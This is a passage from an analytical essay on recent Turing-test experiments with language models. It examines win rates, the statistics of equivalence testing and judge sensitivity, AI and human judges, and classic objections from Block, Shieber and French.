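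But their data give this explanation little support. Game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and all four machine games that ended within five minutes produced a correct verdict. This is weak evidence either way, because with only one error to explain, their analysis could hardly have found an effect of time.

LLaMA gives a better comparison because it played with the persona prompt against online participants under both of Jones and Bergen's time limits. Its win rate was 65 per cent in games of up to five minutes and 56 per cent in games of up to fifteen. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would occur by chance about one time in nine, so the fall is suggestive at most. Within the five-minute studies, interrogators did better against LLaMA in longer games. Extra time may well help interrogators somewhat, but these figures give no reason to think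 it would reduce a win rate from 73 per cent to 3 per cent.

The model and prompt also differed, and these differences probably matter more. GPT-4o, which is newer than GPT-4-Turbo, won only 21 per cent of its five-minute games with the short prompt. Temtsin and colleagues told GPT-4-Turbo to pose as a student and choose its own personality, but also to answer in formal language, ask few questions in return and make frequent grammatical errors. This is a strange way for a student to chat, and very different from the slangy character that worked for Jones and Bergen. We can't conclude from GPT-4-Turbo's failure with this prompt in the New Zealand study that GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 would fail without a time limit. An experimenter could find out by running one model with one prompt under both sets of rules.

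### Finding no difference

A trial in Finland also had no time limit but had the opposite outcome. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be hard for a language model because the training data contains less of it and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from formal Finnish. They used ChatGPT 5.2 and let the model write its own role prompt, so the result would depend less on the researchers' skill at inventing a character.

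Thirty-six people each served as both judge and human respondent during the same session. A judge typed a question, saw one human answer and one from the machine, chose between them, and rated their confidence. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict. Sessions lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. The software gave the model the approximate length of the human's answer, so that judges would not identify the machine by the length of its answers.

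Seventeen of the final verdicts were right and sixteen were wrong. Segersven and Henttonen counted the other three as undecided because those judges had chosen the lowest confidence rating. They scored the trial by subtracting the number of wrong verdicts from the number of right ones and dividing by 36, which gives 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect identification. They had announced in advance that the machine would pass if this score did not differ significantly from 0, so it passed.

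A rule of this kind makes small experiments easier for a machine to pass. A significance test measures how surprising the results would be if the judges were only guessing, and with few games only a lopsided score is surprising enough. If none of the 36 Finnish judges had been undecided, about 24 would have had to be right for the machine to fail. Judges who could identify the machine 60 per cent of the time would reach 24 correct verdicts in only about a quarter of such trials, and the machine would pass the rest. The 95 per cent interval around the Finnish score runs from about 35 to 68 per cent accuracy, counting each undecided verdict as half right. The trial therefore rules out judges who are nearly always right, as they were in New Zealand, but not judges who are right two times in three.

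Even Goostman might have passed by this rule. If the twenty judges it failed to convince all identified it correctly, overall accuracy was 67 per cent, which with only thirty games is not significantly different from 50 per cent on the usual two-sided test.

The same problem affects part of Jones and Bergen's study. GPT-4.5 with the short prompt won 32 of its 76 games (42 per cent) against online participants, which was not significantly below chance. With the same win rate over ten times as many games, it would have failed by a wide margin. Jones and Bergen recognise that their criterion means "confirming a null result", and they use ELIZA to address this. But the ELIZA result shows that the interrogators could detect a very large difference, and it remains unclear whether they could detect a moderate one.

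Statisticians deal with this by reversing the burden of proof. In an *equivalence test*, the experimenter sets in advance the smallest difference that would matter, and then has to show that the true difference is smaller. With a margin of five percentage points, the machine passes only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the interrogators' accuracy lies between 45 and 55 per cent. This amounts to two tests, one against an accuracy of 55 per cent or more and the other against 45 per cent or less, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false pass. A small trial produces a wide interval, so the machine fails for lack of evidence.

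The number of games needed follows from the width of that interval. If interrogators are guessing, the standard error of their accuracy over *n* games is 0.5/√*n*. The interval extends 1.645 standard errors on each side of the observed accuracy. The observed accuracy will also miss 50 per cent by some amount, and it stays within 1.282 standard errors in 80 per cent of trials. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing a machine that truly matches, the two distances together must fit inside the margin:

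(1.645 + 1.282) × 0.5/√*n* ≤ 0.05.

This gives an *n* of about 860. A margin of ten points would need only about 215 games, but a machine could then pass even if interrogators are right 58 or 59 per cent of the time.

The games must also be independent, because an experimenter learns less from twenty verdicts by one gullible interrogator than from one verdict by each of twenty people. In the five-minute studies, Jones and Bergen had each interrogator meet each persona-prompted model once. This largely avoids the problem for interrogators, although the same people served as human witnesses in several games.

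No machine in these trials played close to 860 games; GPT-4.5 played the most, with 254. LLaMA with the persona came closest to an even score in the five-minute studies, and UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes its 56 per cent as "statistically indistinguishable" from the humans' results. Interrogators were right in 44 per cent of its 247 games, with a 90 per cent interval of about 39 to 49 per cent. Because this interval extends below 45, the data do not establish a match to within five points.

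They do establish the narrower point that these interrogators, taken as a whole, were not better than chance at finding the human when the alternative was LLaMA. The upper end of the interval for their accuracy is 49 per cent. For GPT-4.5 with the persona, it is about 32 per cent. If a pass only means that interrogators cannot pick out the human, Jones and Bergen have strong evidence of a pass, and fewer than 860 games would have been enough to get it. LLaMA's result with the students alone is less secure, since those interrogators were right 55 per cent of the time and the interval runs up to about 62 per cent.

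The average over all interrogators can also hide differences among them. LLaMA's 56 per cent combines 45 per cent with students and 65 per cent with online participants. An accuracy of 50 per cent could come from two groups of equal size, one always right and the other always wrong.

### Can a machine win too often?

A machine that wins 73 per cent of its games against humans is still distinguishable from them, because reversing every verdict would give an accuracy of 73 per cent. The total variation distance between what an interrogator sees with the machine in the left window and with the machine in the right window must therefore be at least 0.46. Jones told the university that it is "relatively easy" to prompt these models to be indistinguishable from humans, but GPT-4.5's results do not fit the word "indistinguishable".

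In practice, an interrogator would have to know when to reverse their verdict. Someone who reversed it in every game would have been wrong about ELIZA 77 per cent of the time. Participants also had no chance to learn when to reverse, because Jones and Bergen gave them no feedback between rounds.

Jones and Bergen discuss this objection and still call the result a pass. They point out that people also differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, interrogators might regularly prefer one for their personality or writing style, and nobody would conclude that the winner was not human. On this view, a machine needs only to seem more human than most of its human opponents, just as it might write better poems than most people. They add that people might have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also received instructions to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

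This is a reasonable defence of the word "pass", and it agrees with Giunti's rule, which sets the threshold at a win rate of 50 per cent *or more*. But the analogy depends on how much real people vary, which Jones and Bergen did not measure. They could measure it by pairing two human witnesses and telling the interrogator, falsely, that one is a machine. If some people win about 73 per cent of such games, GPT-4.5 performed like an unusually convincing person. Its score lies outside the human range if even the best people win only 60 per cent, and in that case it succeeded by doing something that people do not do.

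Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025) argue instead, in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, that a machine can do no better than 50 per cent, and that if interrogators do worse than chance, the experimenters have made a mistake. They also criticise the design of the five-minute games because participants switched between the roles of interrogator and witness, met several machines in a row and earned nothing extra for a correct verdict. They see the roughly one quarter of verdicts that favoured ELIZA as a further sign of a poor set-up.

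They built a stricter test with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants kept to one role and had to pass a short quiz on the instructions. If the interrogator was right, both the interrogator and the human witness received a 50-cent bonus, which doubled their pay. Interrogators facing a model with a human-like persona were right in 22 of 31 games, or 71 per cent. In a simpler version, interrogators had two minutes with a single witness and were right in 18 of 41 games.

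The comparison shows that the same model can pass or fail depending on the rules, but it is weak evidence about GPT-4.5. Rahimov and colleagues used a version of Llama with about one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while Jones and Bergen used one with 405 billion. The two versions of the test also differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the bonus.

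Their general claim is partly right. For a machine that is supposed to *match* people, the best possible win rate is 50 per cent, and 73 per cent is as far from that as 27 per cent. But interrogators' accuracy can also fall below 50 per cent in a well-run game if they have mistaken ideas about how machines write and the machine's replies exploit them, so a low score does not show that the experimenters went wrong.

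Whether a win rate above 50 per cent counts as success therefore depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone worried about fraud needs to know how often people take the machine for a human, and for that purpose 73 per cent is more alarming than 50. Someone who wants to argue that the machine shares some property with people, because a judge could not tell them apart, needs a win rate close to 50 per cent. At 73 per cent, the judge has responded to a difference between them, so the argument's premise is false. Jones and Bergen propose letting interrogators practise with feedback, which would show whether people can learn to use that difference to find the human.

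## Whether a pass shows a close imitation or a weak judge

Practice can help interrogators only if the machine's messages contain some sign of their source. When a judge fails to pick out the machine, the transcript may contain no such sign, in which case no judge could have done better, or it may contain one that the judge missed. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond pass or fail*, call the first a failure of encoding and the second a failure of readout, and point out that standard Turing tests conflate them.

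An experimenter can test whether a pass shows a close imitation or a weak judge by giving the same transcripts to another judge. If the new judge succeeds, the transcripts contained a sign that the first judge missed. If the new judge also fails, there might still be a sign that someone else would find. Showing that a judge was weak is therefore much easier than showing that an imitation was close.

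### Sensitivity

Accuracy is a poor measure for comparing judges because it also depends on how strongly a judge favours one answer. Psychologists remove this bias by calculating *sensitivity*, written d′:

d′ = z(*h*) − z(*a*)

Here *h* is the share of machines that the judge calls machines, and *a* is the share of people that the judge calls machines. The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Thus z(0.31) is about −0.5, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.93) is about 1.5.

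A judge who says "machine" for 69 per cent of machines and 31 per cent of people has a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5), or 1. A more suspicious judge, who says "machine" for 93 per cent of machines and 69 per cent of people, has a d′ of 1.5 − 0.5, which is also 1. If half the witnesses are machines, the suspicious judge is right 62 per cent of the time and the first judge 69 per cent, although they separate the two sources equally well. A d′ of 0 means that the judge does not separate them, and a negative d′ means that the judge says "machine" more often for people than for machines.

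In an experiment at Université Paris Cité, seven language models from about mid-2025 each put up to ten questions to a hidden partner, according to the Hungarian news site Qubit's *Az AI sem ismeri fel az AI-t a fordított Turing-teszten* (2026). They judged the partner human in 123 of 140 tests with real people and in 95 of 98 tests with the AI witness. Their combined sensitivity works out at about −0.7, which is worse than chance. They scored well with real people because they answered "human" nearly every time, not because they could tell people from AI.

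### Written answers about short stories

Zhao and colleagues took their texts from the Strange Stories test, which psychologists use to measure how well someone understands what other people are thinking. Each short story involves, for example, a lie, an ironic remark or a misunderstanding, and ends with an open question about a character. They collected answers from people, from GPT-4 and later from GPT-5. They kept only answers that earned full marks, so that judges could not use mistakes to tell whether a person or a model wrote an answer. They did not tell the models to imitate people.

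They then paired each AI answer with a human answer to the same question, which gave 119 pairs for GPT-4 and 120 for GPT-5. Each of 3,824 people read one story and one pair. Half had to pick the AI's answer and half the human's. GPT-4 and GPT-5 also judged the pairs that contained their own answers. The table gives each judge's sensitivity.

| Judge | AI answers from | Asked to find the AI answer | Asked to find the human answer |
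|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

In this kind of test, a sensitivity of 0.77 means being right about two-thirds of the time, and 0.27 about 55 per cent of the time. GPT-5's figures correspond to roughly 85 to 90 per cent.

People who could tell the answers apart equally well in both tasks should have scored about the same in each. The gap between 0.77 and 0.27 suggests that something drew them slightly towards GPT-5's answer, whichever answer they were looking for. GPT-4 had this problem more severely as a judge. It tended to pick the longer answer in both tasks, and the AI answers were usually longer, so it did fairly well at finding the AI and worse than chance at finding the human.

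To measure how much the answers revealed about their source, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier on twelve features, including length, typos, punctuation, repetition and tone. It identified the source correctly for 98.3 per cent of the GPT-4 pairs and 92.5 per cent of the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-5's answers were therefore somewhat more like people's, but human performance fell mostly because judges missed differences that were still there.

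The features that distinguished the models' answers from people's had also changed. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. GPT-5's were about as long as people's and still had few typos, but their punctuation was denser. Human judges still gave weight to length, which no longer helped, and made little use of punctuation and typos. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the judges were relying on rules of thumb learnt from earlier models.

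The classifier had an advantage over the people because it learned from labelled pairs, while each person judged a single pair without practice. GPT-5 is a fairer comparison, since it had no labelled examples either. It was judging answers from its own model, which may have helped, although GPT-4 did badly in the same position. GPT-5's explanation of how it decided was less reliable than its verdicts. For example, its explanation listed greater detail as a sign of an AI author, but it was more likely to call the more detailed answer human.

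### Transcripts of live games

These judges read finished answers and could not ask questions. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to Turing's game by reusing transcripts from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, leaving out the shortest dialogues and keeping 557 pairs. In each pair, the same interrogator talks to a person in one dialogue and a machine in the other, and a new judge must say which witness is the person.

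The human interrogators had been right in 54.6 per cent of these games. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right for 77.9 per cent of the pairs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for 75.9 per cent. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns typical of language models, reached 89.4 per cent when given only the witnesses' messages. By the formula for the ideal judge, GPTZero's accuracy implies that the total variation distance between the two possible arrangements of a pair is about 0.79 or more.

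This is strong evidence that the machines did well in these games mainly because the interrogators missed the signs. The interrogators' questions had drawn out enough evidence to identify most of the machines, since the new judges could not add any questions. However, the interrogators had to hold two conversations and decide within five minutes, while the software could read a complete transcript. An ordinary reader also probably can't see some of what GPTZero measures.

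The prompt that gave the machine a slangy young persona affected the judges very differently.

| Judge | Right without a persona | Right with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Human interrogators | 68.5% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.8% | 59.0% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. If Claude had been the only second judge, an experimenter might have concluded that the persona had removed nearly every sign that the text came from a machine. GPTZero's result shows that the signs the persona removed were mostly the ones that people and language models rely on.

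The order reversed for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Claude and GPT-5.5 identified it every time, but GPTZero was right in only 59.0 per cent of cases. Hager and colleagues conclude that GPTZero detects language models rather than AI in general. ELIZA's replies lack the statistical patterns that GPTZero relies on, though any reader who knows chatbots would easily see that they are mechanical.

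A machine can be a worse judge than a person. GPT-3.5 was right for only 39.9 per cent of the pairs, well below the human interrogators' rate. The better machine judges were newer than the machines they judged and may have seen text from those machines in training. Hager and colleagues do not know whether these judges would do as well against witnesses of their own generation, or against a different persona.

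### Where people were the better judges

People did better than off-the-shelf AI judges when the evidence was speech. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded volunteers talking to nine AI systems that listen and reply aloud, in conversations that mostly lasted 20 to 60 seconds. In an online game, 397 participants listened to these recordings, to conversations between two people, and to dialogues read out by text-to-speech software. They judged whether one of the speakers was human or a machine, and were right 72.8 per cent of the time. All nine off-the-shelf AI judges did worse, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 62.8 per cent of the time.

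Overall accuracy is misleading here because about two thirds of the recordings in the AI judges' test had a machine speaker. A judge who always said "machine" would have scored 67 per cent and beaten Gemini. Sensitivity (d′) is a better comparison. The published rates give human listeners a d′ of about 1.5 for telling the nine speech systems from people. GPT-4o's audio version had the highest d′ of the off-the-shelf AI judges, about 1.2, compared with about 0.8 for Gemini. GPT-4o's overall accuracy was only 41 per cent because it called nearly everything human. People still did better, but by less than the accuracy figures suggest.

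Li and colleagues then trained their own judge on 1,056 labelled conversations. It rates a speaker on 18 features of human conversation and bases its verdict on those ratings. It was right 96 per cent of the time, so even the human listeners had missed much of the available evidence.

Training also complicates the largest comparison of human and AI judges. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and ten AI judges. The judges saw responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems to six tasks, such as writing image captions, holding a conversation and estimating colours. Simple AI judges distinguished human from AI responses better than people did. Human judges identified AI captions as AI only 46 per cent of the time, but this figure alone is a poor measure of how well they could tell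 the difference, which also depends on how often they mistook people's captions for AI.

In most of these tests, the AI judges had trained on labelled examples and the people had no training. So Zhang and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which people received feedback and a classifier learned from only as many examples as the people saw. People did better than the classifier on colour estimates, but the classifier still did better on object detection and on predictions of where a person would look. Practice therefore explains some of the difference between human and machine judges, though apparently not all of it.

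### How interrogators go wrong

An interrogator can fail by asking unhelpful questions or by misreading the replies. In Jones and Bergen's transcripts, 61 per cent of games included small talk and only 12 per cent included a test of knowledge or reasoning. Interrogators sent each witness only about four messages, so small talk left little room for anything else. If the machine had a weakness in reasoning, most of these transcripts would contain no sign of it, however carefully someone read them.

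Small talk brings out a witness's personality and writing style, which the persona prompt supplied. Many interrogators also seem to have treated faults as evidence of a person. Neuroscience News' *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* attributes the machines' success partly to relatable mistakes. Treating faults as evidence of a person worked in the short-story experiment, where typos did point to a human author, but it stops working once somebody instructs the machine to make mistakes. In the Paris experiment, AI witnesses with detailed instructions to write briefly and include an occasional typo escaped detection in all 49 of their tests.

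People have also long been willing to see a mind in very simple programs, a tendency known as the *ELIZA effect*. ELIZA only picks out keywords and rearranges the user's phrases, but some of its early users confided in it as if it understood them. Interrogators chose ELIZA over a real person in 23 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games, but the ELIZA effect may not explain all of these choices. Some interrogators gave nearly the opposite reason, saying that ELIZA seemed too rude to be an AI, because they expected a machine to behave like a polite modern assistant.

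These interrogators made the same kind of mistake as the people who looked for long answers from GPT-5. To decide which witness is the machine, a judge needs an accurate idea of how both machines and people write. The judges had in mind chatbots newer than ELIZA and older than GPT-5, which helped both systems.

### Experience, time and acquaintance

If judges make mistakes partly because their ideas about machines are out of date, people who use AI often should do better. In the speech study, the participants most familiar with AI were right 78.8 per cent of the time, and the least familiar 64.2 per cent. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's answer, but found no advantage when the task was to pick the human's answer or when the AI answers came from GPT-4.

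In Jones and Bergen's games, interrogators' accuracy had no consistent relationship with how much they said they knew about language models or how often they used chatbots, possibly because the persona hid the habits that regular users would recognise. The people compared already differed in other ways, so these comparisons cannot show that using chatbots makes someone a better judge.

Longer conversations do not reliably make judgments more accurate either. Hager and colleagues found no steady improvement with length, for people or software, though they had few long dialogues. They suggest that extra messages may give the machine more opportunity to adapt as well as giving the judge more evidence.

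Knowing the person the machine imitates should be a larger advantage, because the judge can compare the replies with one individual instead of with people in general. *Who are you?* tests this with the Personal Imitation Game, in which an impostor pretends to be someone the interrogator knows. Ten groups of three acquaintances played without a machine, and interrogators picked the right person in 17 of 30 rounds. Those who chose wrongly were still 72 per cent confident on average, compared with 86 per cent for those who chose correctly.

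For the machine version, the researchers built an impersonator of the paper's lead author. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro access to about 434,000 messages from ten years of his conversations, along with a personality test, a description of his writing style and a short autobiography. The interrogators were friends and colleagues who had known him for two to thirteen years. The researchers did not tell them about the machine until the session was over. When asked just before being told, 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected that a player might be an AI. Interrogators chose the machine in 7 of 10 rounds when it competed with one of his friends at imitating him. When it competed with the author himself, they chose the author in 13 of 20 rounds.

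Neither result differs significantly from chance. The 95 per cent interval for accuracy in the rounds against the author is 43 to 82 per cent, so his friends may have been guessing or may have been quite good at recognising him. They did notice plausible signs, such as the machine using too many emojis and repeating a greeting in the same format three times. It also did not object to an insult, though one friend said the author would have. A friend who chose correctly mentioned that the author had referred to New Orleans, where they had been to a bachelor party.

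The rules took away much of the friends' advantage, because players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper. The researchers wanted to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?", which could expose an impostor immediately but would show only that the impostor lacked one fact. The best evidence that acquaintance matters comes from the Individual Turing Test, a separate experiment cited in the paper that also used one person's message archive. Current imitation methods failed to fool people who knew the person but did far better with strangers.

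### Detectable differences that may not matter

A judge who identifies the machine has found some difference, but it may not be one that matters. In the short-story experiment, Zhao and colleagues kept only answers with full marks, yet the classifier could still tell GPT-5's answers from people's 92.5 per cent of the time. It relied largely on punctuation and typos, which have no bearing on whether the writer understood the story.

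The speech systems failed for similarly limited reasons. Listeners rated them close to people for logical coherence and for remembering earlier parts of the conversation. They sounded artificial mainly because their rhythm was flat, they misplaced stress, they left out breaths and "ums", and they agreed and apologised too much. Across the six tasks Zhang and colleagues studied, how well a system imitated people was only weakly related to its scores on conventional performance measures.

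A large total variation distance therefore removes only the general guarantee that a close match would have given, and does not show that a machine is worse than a person at anything in particular. An evaluator has to check each important property directly. For example, someone who wants GPT-5 to write letters to patients should have a pharmacist check the doses. Prompting it to add a few typos and use less punctuation would make the letters harder to tell from a doctor's, but would not correct any wrong doses.

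## What a pass shows about ability

Anyone who infers an ability from a pass assumes that a machine without the ability would have failed. The best reason to assume this is that the interrogator may ask about anything.

### The case for the test

Turing thought that questions and answers could cover "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour". A program that can discuss only one subject fails as soon as the interrogator changes it. The interrogator doesn't have to cover every subject, because the ones that will come up can't be predicted. Oral examiners rely on this too. If a syllabus has 200 topics and the examiner picks six at random, a student who has prepared only half the topics has about a 1 in 70 chance of being ready for all six.

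The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the Turing test in a 1985 chapter, later reprinted (Dennett, *Can Machines Think?*, 2004). He assumed that nothing could win the imitation game without being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things, so a quick probe could reveal a broad ability. He called the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and challenged anyone to improve on it.

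Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculates how strongly a random sample of conversations can support a claim about all possible conversations. He suggests that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would reply sensibly in more than half of them. A machine without that capacity would reply sensibly in at least 75 of 100 randomly drawn conversations less than once in 500 trials. For at least 750 of 1,000 conversations, the figure is roughly once in 10^27 trials.

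He also explains why a performance can settle whether someone has certain properties. A boy can fake a cold to stay at home, because a cold is a hidden cause of the symptoms. But if someone has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only pretending to be fluent. Shieber observes that people who trust the Turing test think intelligence is like fluency, while people who reject it think intelligence is like a cold.

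The calculation requires the tester to draw conversations at random, but real interrogators don't. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, interrogators made small talk far more often than they tested knowledge or reasoning, so the sample was skewed towards easier topics.

### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known objection to the test would apply even if interrogators asked about everything. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that could pass a test of any fixed length without being intelligent. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else.

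1. Two people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because there are only so many strings of letters that anyone can type in that time.
2. A very large team with enough time could therefore consider everything an interrogator might type at every point in every conversation, and store a sensible reply to it. Block suggests that the team write the replies his Aunt Bertha might give.
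3. A machine with this store could reply sensibly to anything by looking up the conversation so far and typing the stored reply. It would not pass by luck, since it would be ready for every question that the interrogator might have asked instead.
4. This machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". All the intelligence it exhibits belongs to its programmers.
5. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not enough for intelligence.

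Block supports the fourth step with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves to the other board, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. He seems to be a genius, but his brilliant moves are not evidence of his own ability. Shieber adds a version for the Turing test, in which a six-line program takes two tests at once by passing each judge's messages to the other.

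Block rejects the objection that every machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. If programmers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, he regards the intelligence it shows as its own, just as a child's intelligence is not its parents'. But when the lookup machine makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of that very pun.

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) questions the assumption that somebody must have thought of each reply. He supposes that scientists have written a program that models a human mind. Another program could then convert it automatically into a giant table that gives the same replies. McDermott argues that if we credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the table with them too. He concludes that nobody can dismiss the table's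 intelligence out of hand. This conclusion makes Block's fourth step uncertain but doesn't show that it is false.

The objection is much weaker against conclusions about capability. The lookup machine can converse sensibly on any subject for an hour, so a tester would be right to credit it with that ability, but wrong to expect more. The machine could not continue the conversation past the hour. Block accepts that it also could not discuss recent events unless the team kept updating it, although he points out that an intelligent castaway could not discuss them either.

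### The reply from size

Nobody could build Block's machine, because the table would be too large. Suppose the interrogator can choose from a million sensible messages at each turn. This is a low figure. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, so there are about a million (2^20) typical messages of only 20 characters.

The table needs a reply for every possible sequence of messages from the interrogator. With a million possible messages at each turn, it needs a million replies for the first turn, 10^12 for the second, 10^24 for the fourth and 10^300 for the fiftieth. A typical interrogator in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games sent each witness about four messages. At 100 bytes per reply, even the table for four messages would fill a hundred trillion one-terabyte drives.

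Shieber argues that physics limits how large such a table could be. He cites an estimate, based on work on gravity and quantum theory, that the universe can hold about 10^120 bits of information. In the example above, the table would need that many replies by the twentieth turn. For his own calculation, Shieber assumes a much larger capacity of 10^200 bits and still finds that no complete table could cover a conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, which most people can say in under a minute. If the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would be about 800 words.

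Block foresaw this objection and gave an even larger estimate of 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations. He replied that his argument needs only a logically possible machine, because the view he attacks is a claim about what intelligence *is*, and an imaginary counterexample can refute such a claim. He added that limiting the machine's size would concede his main point, since size is a fact about its insides, not its behaviour.

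Shieber grants that a machine could conceivably pass the test by looking up stored replies, so passing does not logically guarantee intelligence. But he argues that if no object in the universe could store all the replies, anything that keeps replying sensibly to freely chosen questions must be doing something other than looking them up. This answer is adequate for someone evaluating a real machine, but it does not justify defining intelligence as the ability to pass the test.

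The same arithmetic applies to language models. LLaMA-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and, at the usual 16 bits each, can hold about 6.5 trillion bits. A table for just two messages from the interrogator would need a trillion replies, leaving six or seven bits for each, roughly enough for one word. The model must therefore be composing most of its replies in some way, but this does not show how well it understands them.

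A partial table remains possible even if a complete one is ruled out. Block suggested a hybrid that combines a modest store of replies with tricks like ELIZA's. Suppose a programmer stores replies to the hundred most likely messages at each of four turns. This takes about a hundred million replies (100^4), which would fit on a laptop. If the hundred messages cover 90 per cent of what interrogators type at each turn, the machine has a stored reply for every turn in 66 per cent of games (0.9^4). Over fifty turns, that falls to about half a per cent. Passing a short test is therefore weak evidence of general ability when the questions are predictable.

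The argument from size also rules out only memorisation. Block describes another computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body to work out what that person would type. It might continue for a decade without needing more storage. Block thinks this computer would not be intelligent either, but fewer readers will agree, because it reproduces everything that happens in the person's brain.

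### Machines built to pass

Block's table exists only to pass the test. Gonçalves (2025) argues in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* that Turing had already excluded such machines, and that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. He quotes a 1951 radio lecture in which Turing warned that someone teaching a machine by choosing its experiences could arrange them so that it grew into a form planned in advance. Turing called this "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside the machine. Turing's objection is close to Block's complaint about Aunt Bertha.

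If Gonçalves is right, ELIZA and the chatbots that competed for the Loebner Prize were never proper candidates for the test. He blames ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, for turning a question about whether machines can learn into one about how easily people are fooled. He argues that most of the standard criticisms of the test apply to Weizenbaum's version.

The textual evidence is less clear than Gonçalves suggests. He holds that Turing expected the machine to make human errors because it learned, not as a trick. Yet Turing also let the machine make deliberate mistakes in both the 1950 paper and the 1952 broadcast.

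Excluding purpose-built machines also makes testing harder, because an interrogator can't tell from a conversation why somebody built the machine. The tester has to look into its history as well. GPT-4.5 is hard to classify. It learnt language from a vast amount of text, and OpenAI did not build it to win imitation games, but Jones and Bergen gave it a persona they had chosen because it did well in trials.

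Gonçalves also offers a reason why Turing chose ordinary people as interrogators. Turing wrote in 1948 that we have little temptation to see intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Experts on machines might therefore explain away anything a machine did. This is a fair worry when experts must decide whether a machine *thinks*, but it doesn't justify excluding chemists from a test of chemistry, where answers are right or wrong whatever the chemist thinks of machines.

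Critics also say that passing the test teaches us nothing about AI. Gonçalves answers that it has led to the discoveries that machine-learning systems generalise markedly better once they exceed certain amounts of data and computing power, and that a machine can master human language from patterns of use, without hand-written rules. The second discovery concerns a real and broad ability, but researchers could have made both by studying the models directly. Imitation games mainly add evidence that ordinary people find the models' language convincing.

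### Ability that a witness has to hide

A tester can also make the opposite error of concluding from a failure that the machine lacks ability. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), the psychologist Robert French separates two claims in Turing's paper. He accepts that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but doubts that anyone could build such a machine, because he thinks only something that had experienced the world as people do could pass.

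French compares the Turing test to a test for flight devised by people on an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. They decide that a thing certainly flies if nobody can tell it from a seagull. Anything that passes can fly, but an aeroplane would fail even though it flies too. In *Peeking Behind the Screen* (2000), he calls Turing's test "too hard and too anthropocentric" to measure intelligence in general.

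French's evidence is a type of question he calls subcognitive, which draws on associations people form without noticing. An interrogator might ask how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. Most people feel it would be a bad name but would struggle to say why. He thought a computer that had not lived a human life would give the wrong ratings, and that an interrogator who had surveyed people beforehand could expose it by comparing its ratings with theirs.

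Turney (2001), in *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, showed that a computer without a body could answer subcognitive questions by using statistics from a very large collection of text. People's writing reflects their experiences, and a machine can learn from it. Language models do this on a far larger scale. Their success in five-minute games counts against French's prediction but doesn't test it directly, because few interrogators are likely to have asked subcognitive questions and none had survey results to compare the answers with.

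French's comparison with seagulls is still apt because a machine can fail the test by being too able. A witness who multiplies nine-digit numbers instantly is obviously a machine. McDermott notes that even a machine playing Aunt Bertha would have to pause before adding 347 and 702, and pause longer before dividing 40803 by 203. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a machine witness that can do this has to hide that ability to pass.

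In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a preprint of their study of five-minute conversations, Jones and Bergen (2025) sorted the reasons interrogators gave for their verdicts. Some interrogators judged a witness to be human because the witness did not know "something that any AI should know" or had made an error. Verdicts based on a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. A machine that always answered as well as it could would have been easier for these interrogators to identify.

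GPT-4.5's win rate fell from 73 to 36 per cent without the persona prompt, although its knowledge of mathematics and history stayed the same. The win rate therefore did not measure general ability. The prompt's description of a character indicated which of the model's many writing styles would convince these interrogators.

Block makes a related distinction between a disposition and a capacity. An intelligent machine has the capacity to act intelligently but might not be disposed to, for example because its programming makes it believe that doing so is against its interests. A failed test shows how a witness behaved under one set of instructions, so a tester who wants to measure capability has to try others.

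### Nine models imitating one another

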